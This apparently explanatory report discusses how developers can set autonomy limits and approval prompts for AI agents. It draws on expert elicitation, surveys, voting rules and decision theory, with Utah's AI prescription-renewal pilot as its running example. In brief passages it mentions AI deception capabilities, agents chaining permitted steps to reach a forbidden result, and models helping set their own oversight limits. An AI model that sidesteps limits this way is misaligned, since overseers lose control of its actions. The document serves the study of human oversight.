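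Experts may also give too little attention to harms they rarely see. Michelle Mello, who wrote the article, points out that many patients face physical or cost barriers to visiting a doctor. Smith sees the patients whose condition has changed since their last prescription, but he is less likely to see those who ran out of medicine because they couldn't get an appointment.

The choice of comparison is another value judgement that can look technical. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should need access to patients' health records. It weighs the benefits of access against the information US clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is a sensible way to find out whether the AI would make care worse, but a patient might reasonably want software that handles thousands of renewals to meet a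 higher standard than one hurried doctor.

### Collecting estimates

When nobody can measure a quantity directly, researchers can use expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine experts' estimates. The best-established version is the Delphi method, which Lorenz and Fritz (2026) trace to the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and then revise their estimates over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Sharing reasons can also reveal that two experts gave different numbers only because they understood the question differently.

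Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. In later rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers along with the written reasons. On average, they gave a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or skill in cyberattacks, would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the figure was 12 per cent.

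The 21.5 per cent average has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, which shows how much the average might vary among similar panels. The interval doesn't allow for such experts all being too worried or all too relaxed. Saeri and colleagues state that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also did not ask which precautions work, although a developer choosing between an approval prompt and a spending cap would most want to know that.

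The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi process. Experts research a question, estimate the answer privately, discuss their differences and then estimate again. The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the protocol to estimate how much language models would help people carry out attacks, including cyberattacks.

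To reduce overconfidence, experts using the IDEA protocol each give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. For example, a pharmacist might estimate that a doctor would refuse 40 of 1,000 automated renewals, with a range of 20 to 100 and 80 per cent confidence. To compare her range with those of colleagues who were 90 per cent confident, the organisers can multiply the distance from her best guess to each limit by 90/80, or 1.125. Her lower limit becomes 40 − (20 × 1.125) = 17.5, and her upper limit becomes 40 + (60 × 1.125) = 107.5.

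### Scoring the experts

Stretching the ranges makes them comparable but does not show whose estimates to trust. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, point out that people turn to expert judgement when other data do not exist, which makes its accuracy hard to check. Roger Cooke's classical model addresses this with calibration questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon find out. For a study of agents, the questions could come from unpublished test records. Experts might estimate how many of 1,000 test payments went to the wrong company, or what share of users refused a dangerous command planted among their approval prompts.

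Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the two scores that determine an expert's weight. The calibration score measures how well the expert's stated probabilities fit the true answers. The information score is higher when the expert concentrates her probability on a narrower range of values.

Suppose an expert gives three figures for each of 20 quantities. She thinks the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being below her lowest figure, a 50 per cent chance of being below her middle figure and a 95 per cent chance of being below her highest. Her figures divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent. If she is well calibrated, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the 20 true values should fall in these intervals. The table compares her results with a colleague's.

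| | Below the lowest figure | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above the highest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Expert | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Colleague | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Half of the true values fell outside the expert's 90 per cent ranges, when only about two in 20 should have done so. The test statistic measures how far the observed counts (O) are from the expected counts (E):

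2 × Σ O ln(O/E) = 2 × (5 ln 5 + 5 ln(5/9) + 5 ln(5/9) + 5 ln 5) ≈ 20.4.

The organisers compare this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four counts must total 20, so any three of them determine the fourth. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad, which is about 0.00014. The colleague's statistic is about 0.9, which gives a score of about 0.83.

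An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Even if the overconfident expert's narrower ranges gave her three times her colleague's information score, she would get only about 0.05 per cent of their combined weight. The method therefore gives almost no credit for precise answers that turn out to be wrong.

Analysts have tested these weights on calibration questions held back from the scoring. In 26 of 33 studies done after 2006, the weighted combination did better than weighting all the experts equally. But the advantage depends on good calibration questions. An expert who is accurate about misdirected payments may be badly wrong about something that has never happened, such as thousands of agents falling for the same fraud at once.

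Calibration questions are much harder to find for the catastrophic risks discussed in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, because there are no past catastrophes against which to check a forecast. Ordinary agent errors are common enough to provide plenty of calibration questions, so the classical model suits decisions about everyday autonomy limits better than decisions about catastrophe.

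Jackson and colleagues also note that risk models can give different estimates of harm but the same result for which intervention works best. Similarly, experts might disagree about whether an agent misdirects one payment in 200 or one in 2,000, yet all expect a spending cap to prevent more loss than another approval prompt. That agreement may be enough for a developer choosing between the cap and the prompt.

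### Where AI experts and workers differ

WORKBank, the survey in which workers rated tasks from their own jobs, also includes ratings from AI experts. Shao and colleagues recruited 52 experts, including doctoral students, researchers and engineers, from institutions such as Stanford, MIT, Google and xAI. At least two experts rated each of the 844 tasks on how well current AI could automate it and how much human involvement it required.

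The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.539 for automation and 0.511 for human involvement. They agreed much more than they would by chance, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against relying on data with an alpha below about 0.667. A developer should therefore be wary of basing a limit on the expert rating of any single task.

Shao and colleagues used majority votes to assign each task two levels of human involvement, one from workers and one from experts. The two levels matched for 26.9 per cent of tasks, not far above the 20 per cent that would match if both groups chose among the five levels at random. Workers chose more human involvement than experts did for 47.5 per cent of tasks, and less for about a quarter.

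The experts were judging what was technically feasible, whereas at least some workers were probably saying what they wanted, so the difference between their answers doesn't show that workers underestimate AI. The experts thought that an AI agent could do most of a travel agent's tasks alone. A travel agent might agree and still want to approve every change to a honeymoon booking, because the couple will call her if the hotel is full.

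If workers did answer the literal question about how much collaboration a task needs, they and the AI experts disagree about a fact, and either group could be wrong. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers may not know what agents can do, and that some may hide their real views because they fear for their jobs. AI experts may never have done the work. An expert reading the description "analyze credit data and financial statements" won't learn from it how often a borrower's accounts omit something important. Researchers could settle the dispute by having agents do the task with different amounts of human help, then asking people who don't know which version they are seeing to judge the results.

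Expert ratings are also a poor substitute for asking workers what they want. The correlation between how well experts thought AI could do a task and how much workers wanted it automated was only 0.17.

The ratings are also old, describing AI as it was in early 2025, when the experts judged that an agent could not do most of a mathematician's tasks without continuous human involvement. Agents have become much more capable since then, and they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the researchers say the work needs continual updating. If experts rated the tasks again today, they would probably see less need for human involvement, and the gap between them and workers could widen even if workers' views stayed the same.

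### Who counts as an expert

Setting an agent's autonomy limit for prescription refills takes several kinds of knowledge. The developer knows how the model fails, a doctor or pharmacist knows what a wrong renewal does to a patient, and a safety engineer knows how well tired people check a machine's work. For invoices, an accountant would be more useful than a doctor. Participants in Jackson's workshop observed that people with deep knowledge of both AI and the field where it will be used are especially rare. A panel may therefore have to combine specialists and ask each only about what they know.

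Utah chose a narrower group of experts. Perrone reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the refill pilot. Smith and his colleagues on the medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and he says they were essentially told "no, you don't have a say in it". Doctors are the right people to ask which drugs become dangerous when a patient's health changes, even if they have no veto over the pilot. The state has since removed several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, from the pilot's list in response to safety concerns.

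How researchers choose experts can also affect how much concern they find. Saeri and colleagues looked for people who work on AI risk, some of whom put themselves forward, and warn that such people may be more concerned than AI experts in general. In 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences for the Pew Research Center study *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of these experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. A regulator might get very different advice depending on which of these two groups of AI experts it consulted.

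The gap between Pew's experts and the public may reflect differences in circumstances as well as knowledge. Seventy-six per cent of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public. A researcher whose career depends on AI and a telemarketer who may lose her job to it can give different answers and both be right.

The experts were also divided. Among men, 63 per cent expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of women. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts at private companies. The survey can't show whether this is because company experts know more about their employers' safeguards or because they are reluctant to think badly of their employers.

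Among the experts, 57 per cent wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, compared with 55 per cent of the public. Knowing little about AI therefore does not fully explain why people want more control. The question was broad, though, and did not cover which actions an agent should need approval for.

In Utah, each side has accused the other of a financial motive. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended in its letter to the state that the pilot be suspended immediately, and complained that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to have medical professionals review it. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank founded by a co-founder of the software company Palantir, told Perrone that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from doctors and other health workers who fear for their income. Even if both accusations are true, they don't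 show whether an AI can safely renew a prescription for a blood thinner.

Some researchers hope to use language models in place of scarce experts. Jackson and colleagues describe some recent work as promising, with models' risk estimates highly correlated with those of human experts or with known results. But they warn of circularity, because the system making the estimate is the same kind as the one being assessed. A model asked how closely people should supervise agents would in effect be helping to set its own limits.

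Calibration questions don't remove conflicts of interest, because a doctor employed by Doctronic could answer 20 questions about past renewals honestly and still bias her estimate of future harm in the company's favour. Anonymity may make it easier for her to contradict her employer, but it also hides her conflict of interest from readers unless the organisers publish estimates separately for company doctors and independent ones.

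Blind review would be a stronger safeguard where cases already exist. Utah has begun an independent review of the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare. The reviewers could mix Doctronic's decisions with renewals by ordinary doctors, remove anything that identifies who made each one, and ask independent doctors and pharmacists to mark the dangerous ones. Someone who wanted the AI to fail or succeed would then not know which decisions it had made. The review would also show how often ordinary doctors renew a drug they should have stopped.

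## Turning ratings into a rule

Even with reliable answers from the right people, a developer still has to decide how many of them must accept a level of autonomy before it becomes the limit. That decision can matter as much as the answers. The table shows the 2,601 answers that Wheeler and colleagues collected when they asked US adults how much of various everyday tasks they would want a capable AI to do. Because of rounding, the shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent.

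| Amount the AI should do | Chose this answer | Chose this or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 100% |
| A little | 17.7% | 84.1% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% | 66.4% |
| A lot | 25.8% | 40.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Suppose the limit is the highest level that enough people accept, and that anyone who wants one level also accepts every level below it. Under majority rule, the limit is "a moderate amount", which 66.4 per cent accept. That is just short of two-thirds, so a two-thirds rule lowers the limit to "a little", as does an 80 per cent rule. If everyone has to accept the limit, the AI may not do anything. If the most popular answer wins, the limit is "a lot", which beat "a moderate amount" by 0.2 percentage points.

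The two-thirds rule failed by only about ten answers. Even if each answer had come from a different, randomly chosen person, the margin of error would be about 1.8 points, so the data can't show whether two-thirds of such people want at least "a moderate amount". A developer who chose the threshold after seeing these results would in effect be choosing the limit, so there is good reason to announce the threshold first.

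The example also pools very different tasks. For mental health and emotional support, 31.8 per cent of answers were "none", so 68.2 per cent were "a little" or more. An 80 per cent rule would keep AI out of those tasks, although the same rule applied to the pooled answers lets it do a little of everything.

It also treats the level people want as the most they would tolerate. For example, someone who enjoys planning her holidays may want no help but not object to an agent that does the planning. A respondent who chose "the entire amount" may have no use for an agent that stops halfway. A survey meant to set a ceiling should instead ask people for the most permissive limit they would accept.

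### Medians and honest answers

Majority rule on an ordered scale gives the median, the middle answer when the answers are lined up from lowest to highest. The median depends only on the order of the levels, but an average also depends on how far apart the developer places them. With the levels scored from 0 to 4, Wheeler's answers average 2.06, close to "a moderate amount". If "the entire amount" were scored 10 instead of 4, the average would be 2.96, close to "a lot". The median would be "a moderate amount" in both cases.

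In 1948 the economist Duncan Black gave a stronger reason to use the median. He assumed that each person has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that, under this assumption, the median favourite cannot lose a majority vote against any other level. If someone proposes a lower level, the person in the middle and everyone with a higher favourite prefer the median, and together they make up at least half the group. The same argument works in reverse against a higher level.

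The median also gives people no reason to exaggerate. Suppose five people name the most an agent should spend without approval, and their honest answers are $10, $20, $30, $40 and $100. The average is $40, but the person who wants $100 could raise it to $100 by saying $400. The median is $30 either way. That person could change it only by naming a figure below $30, which would move it further from $100.

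Many other rules share this property. In 1980 Hervé Moulin identified every rule that treats people equally, never picks a level when another would suit somebody better and nobody worse, and gives nobody a reason to lie. Each of these rules adds a fixed set of extra answers, one fewer than the number of people, to the answers people give, and takes the median of them all. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues call these extra answers phantom votes in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021).

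With five people there are four phantom votes. If two are at the bottom of the scale and two at the top, they cancel out and the limit is still $30. If three are at the bottom and one at the top, we get the 80 per cent rule, and the middle of the nine votes is $20, the highest amount that four of the five people accept. If all four are at the bottom, the most cautious person decides and the limit is $10. People can safely answer honestly under all three rules, so a developer doesn't need to choose a majority over 80 per cent to get honest answers. The choice depends on how much protection people who object should have, and they should have more when the limit is a ceiling than when it is a default.

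Black's assumption is plausible for spending limits but less so for approval prompts. A busy user might most like an agent that pays bills without asking, next prefer to pay them herself, and least like answering prompts all day. Her least favourite option is then in the middle of the scale. Suppose she and two others rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
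|---|---|---|---|
| Busy user | Pay alone | Never pay | Ask first |
| Second user | Ask first | Pay alone | Never pay |
| Third user | Never pay | Ask first | Pay alone |

The median of the first choices is "ask first", yet two of the three users prefer "never pay" to it. Two prefer "pay alone" to "never pay", and two prefer "ask first" to "pay alone", so every option loses to another. The busy user now also has a reason to lie, because she prefers "never pay" to "ask first" and can make it the median by claiming it as her first choice. A survey can detect this problem by asking people to rank the three permissions instead of naming only their favourite.

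### Three questions on one scale

Setting a rule is also difficult because autonomy has several parts. Wheeler and colleagues argue that people judge separately how much of a task an AI carries out, how involved they stay, how far the AI leads, and whether they keep the final decision. A developer might therefore ask about each part and take the median answer for each.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately can produce an arrangement that nobody wants. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three voters who want (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The median of each coordinate is 0, so the result is (0,0,0). For an agent that pays bills, the coordinates could stand for execution, oversight and final authority, with a 1 wherever a person keeps control. The result would then give people control of none of the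 three, although every voter wanted a person to control one.

| | Makes the transfer herself | Watches the agent work | Decides whether to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second user | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third user | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three users wants a different safeguard and no other, so a majority votes against each one, and the agent decides and pays unwatched. If each user would rather have someone else's safeguard than none, they all prefer several other arrangements to this one. The first user could also improve the result by pretending to want the third user's safeguard, which would then have two votes out of three. Jennings and colleagues extend the results on honest voting to several scales, but only if what a person wants on one scale does not depend on the outcome on the others. Safeguards seldom meet that condition, because people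 have less need to approve an agent's actions if they are already watching it.

People could instead judge complete arrangements, such as "the agent prepares each payment and I approve it". These arrangements no longer form a single line from less autonomy to more, so Black's guarantee does not apply. When options differ on several dimensions, majority voting usually has no stable winner, and whoever sets the order of the votes can steer the outcome. A developer could offer three or four workable arrangements and set the limit at one that a large majority finds acceptable, even if it is few people's favourite.

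### Whose answers count, and for whom

The rules so far count everyone equally, a property that social choice theorists call anonymity. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply social choice methods to the control of AI in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They doubt that anonymity is always desirable, because a system may affect some people much more than others. They also point out that a developer who ignores everybody satisfies anonymity, since that treats everyone the same.

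Suppose a survey asks 80 users and 20 people who receive agents' messages whether an agent may send messages without approval. Sixty of the users agree, but only five of the recipients do. If every respondent counts equally, 65 per cent agree. If the recipients as a group have half the total weight, support falls to 50 per cent, which is not a majority. Medians can be weighted too, but the choice of weights then affects the limit. Bachmann and colleagues think that people should also choose the weights democratically, perhaps through a deliberative council advised by experts. A simpler alternative is to require a majority in each group, which avoids the need for weights but would let ten recipients block a permission that all 80 users supported.

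Weighting doesn't help people who never answered. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could speak for some of them, and acknowledge that finding marginalised people takes work that a formal model can't replace. They also recommend checking whether the same group loses repeatedly. If blind users make up 5 per cent of respondents, they could lose every vote on when an agent must stop and ask, even if each vote is fair.

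Many of these conflicts disappear when people can set their own limits. If Wheeler's "moderate amount" applied to everyone, it would be right for about a quarter of respondents, too much for a third and too little for 41 per cent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a similar problem with a security rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate a customer of a small travel agency and be too loose for someone who never wants to share those details.

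Setting personal limits takes effort, though, and people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems for personal permissions. None fully combined low effort for the user, a formally defined policy, and enforcement that does not depend on an AI model's judgement. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, which tended either to ask constantly or to rely on an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, with no way to grant it in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions at all. A good default is still worth having because many people will keep it.

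### When an agent should ask

Ratings give a developer only a rough idea of when a prompt is worth the interruption, and decision theory can make it more precise. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then waited, asked or went ahead, depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, including the annoyance of a needless interruption.

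A similar calculation works for approval prompts. Let *p* be the probability that an action is a mistake, *H* the harm a mistake would do, *q* the chance that the user catches a mistake when asked, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. If it asks, the user pays *c* and still suffers the mistakes she misses, for an expected loss of *c* + (1 − *q*) × *p* × *H*. Asking is cheaper when

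*q* × *p* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose an agent gets one bill in 100 wrong, each mistake costs $200, the user catches 60 per cent of mistakes when asked, and an interruption takes 25 cents' worth of her time. The check is worth 0.6 × 0.01 × $200 = $1.20, so the agent should ask. For a dental appointment with a 2 per cent chance of a $5 mistake, the check is worth 0.6 × 0.02 × $5 = $0.06, so the agent should act. At the bill's error rate, asking becomes worthwhile once a mistake would cost more than about $42. A developer could use that figure as the default spending limit.

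People's preferences enter this calculation through *c* and *H*. A surgeon between operations might put the cost of an interruption at $2, so the agent should pay her bills without asking. She can't judge *p* well, but the developer can measure it. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) uses a related calculation for a robot that must diagnose a failure before repairing it. A robot whose diagnosis is right 40 per cent of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks a person first, so it should ask. At 80 per cent accuracy the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If the penalty for asking is very small, the robot should ask whenever its accuracy is below 82 per cent, and if the penalty is large enough, it should never ask. The calculation depends on the robot's own accuracy, even if a better diagnostic system exists. For the same reason, a default that suits one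 model may be wrong for its successor.

The least reliable number in the formula is probably *q*, because it depends on how many other prompts the user has seen. If *q* falls to 0.05, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused late in a session, checking the bill is worth only 10 cents and the agent should stop asking. But the expected loss from mistakes is still $2 per bill. When *q* is low, the payment needs a different safeguard, such as a delay before the money leaves the account.

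Sometimes the agent should neither act nor ask. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) adds refusal as a third option. Suppose a first invoice from an unknown sender has a 20 per cent chance of being fraudulent, with $1,000 at stake. Even if asking the user to confirm catches 60 per cent of frauds, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.2 × $1,000, or $80, plus the interruption to the user. If the agent would save her only a minute of typing, it should refuse and leave the invoice to her.

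The formula also treats each prompt separately, although one person may supervise several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that need the same person at the same moment. One asks which time zone defines a business day, and the other asks whether a customer may combine two discounts. Each agent could instead search old records for the answer, or do other work that doesn't depend on it. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone can always put the questions in the best order, because answering one delays the others. They also find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, since the person can answer while it works.

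They tested a method that estimates how much the two tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three common rules for when to ask. Their agents ask for missing information, and the model assumes that the person's answers are always correct. This assumption is much safer for a question about time zones than for an approval prompt that follows dozens of others on the same day.

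Wang and colleagues separate the costs of interrupting the user, taking up her time with an answer, and delaying the task, which the simple formula combines in *c*. Delay can easily be the largest of these. If a bill is due tonight and there is a 10 per cent chance that the user won't see the prompt before a $30 late fee applies, the expected cost of delay is $3. That is more than the $1.20 the check is worth, so the agent should pay without asking, though it would have been better to ask last week.

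The formula also omits moral considerations. It adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a user's saved minutes could outweigh harm to a stranger who never agreed to the risk. It gives no weight to a person's wish to decide something herself, even when the agent would decide correctly. It also treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $1, although losing $1 million could ruin someone. An identical fault in a million agents could also cause all its damage on the same day. The formula is therefore better for setting defaults for small, reversible actions that mainly affect the user than for setting ceilings.

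### A combined rule

A developer can combine the different sources of authority by applying the strictest limit that any of them sets. For each action, the law may impose a cap, experts may identify the level above which the risk becomes unacceptable, and an informed public may set a ceiling to protect others. The user can then choose any setting up to the lowest of these. With "never" scored 0, "ask first" 1 and "act alone" 2, the rule is

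permitted level = min(legal cap, expert ceiling, public ceiling, user's setting).

A user who has not chosen a setting gets a default, which the developer can base on the ask-or-act formula and on what similar users prefer. The table applies the rule to four actions, using invented limits.

| Action | Law | Experts | Public | User | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a dental check-up | No limit | No limit | No limit | Act alone | Act alone |
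| Pay the usual electricity bill | No limit | No limit | No limit | Ask first | Ask first |
| Pay a first invoice from an unknown sender | No limit | Ask first | No limit | Act alone | Ask first |
| Tell a new contact about a friend's illness | No limit | Ask first | Never | Act alone | Never |

The public sets no ceiling on the first three actions because those actions mostly concern the user's own time and money. Setting the expert ceiling also requires somebody other than the experts to decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, a regulator might allow one serious loss in 10,000 payments and ask experts which level of autonomy keeps losses within that limit.

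The rule's main advantage is that a mistake in one source need not do much damage. If an enthusiastic public wants agents to pay unknown senders, the expert ceiling still applies. But taking the strictest limit also favours caution, because one overly strict limit is enough to restrict the agent. If three bodies each have a 10 per cent chance of setting a limit too strictly, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Strict limits can also do harm, such as leaving a patient without medicine while the agent waits for approval. Each body should have to name the harm its ceiling prevents and estimate the restriction's downsides, and should set no limit if it can't.

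An agent can also reach a forbidden result through steps that are each permitted. If it may spend up to $40 without asking, it can spend $1,200 in 30 payments. If it may read private messages and write to new contacts, it can reveal the friend's illness without using a tool called "share health information". A daily spending limit solves the first problem. For the second, Michael and Roesner describe systems that label data as private or public and stop private data from reaching public tools, whatever route it takes. But users of these systems can often label only their own requests, so an incoming message from the friend might lack the label it needs.

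Vague categories create a similar gap. If people said an agent may "pay bills", a developer might apply that permission to a new supplier, a tax demand or a fake invoice. Rules should therefore depend on things software can check, such as whether the user has paid this account before, whether the amount is within 20 per cent of the usual figure, and whether the bank can reverse the payment. An action that fits no category should require approval. Bachmann and colleagues argue that people should authorise each use of an AI system separately, because companies often repurpose these systems. This would close most of the gaps, but people would have to answer questions about each extra category. A developer might reasonably ask the public about 20 kinds of action that differ in how easily they can be reversed and who bears the loss, then have specialists assign individual tools to those kinds.

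### Expiry and revision

The inputs to the combined rule become outdated at different speeds. An error rate may be wrong as soon as the developer changes the model, while an objection of principle could last for decades. Wheeler's respondents answered between April and July 2026 about hypothetical agents, and some of them have probably used a real one since. A developer could therefore review the parts of the rule on separate schedules, retesting the expert ceiling with every new model or tool and repeating the public survey every year or two. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a kind of autonomy certificate that could list these schedules.

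A review should happen before its scheduled date if a cluster of reports describes the same harm, or if a large share of users change the same default in the same direction, which suggests that the default no longer suits them. A change in an individual user's life may also call for a review. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of someone who stops trusting a person or organisation they used to trust. A woman who let her agent share her calendar with her husband may need to withdraw that permission on the day they separate. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents let users revise their permissions, an option that most of the proposed systems omit.

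Small movements in a survey should not change a limit. If 1,000 people answer each year and about two-thirds accept an action, sampling error alone can move the result by around four percentage points between one survey and the next. A strict two-thirds rule could then require approval one year, drop the requirement the next and restore it the year after. To prevent this, the developer could loosen the limit only when support reaches 70 per cent and tighten it only when support falls below 64 per cent.

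If a limit expires before anyone has renewed it, keeping it in force would be better than letting the agent act alone or making it ask first. The developer could tighten the limit at once if new evidence of harm appeared, but could not loosen it until people had answered the survey again. A developer whose new model makes far fewer mistakes would then have a good reason to pay for the survey. If the agent became free to act alone when a limit expired, a developer who wanted looser limits would gain by delaying the survey. If every expired permission reverted to "ask first", users would suddenly get many more prompts and would probably stop reading them.
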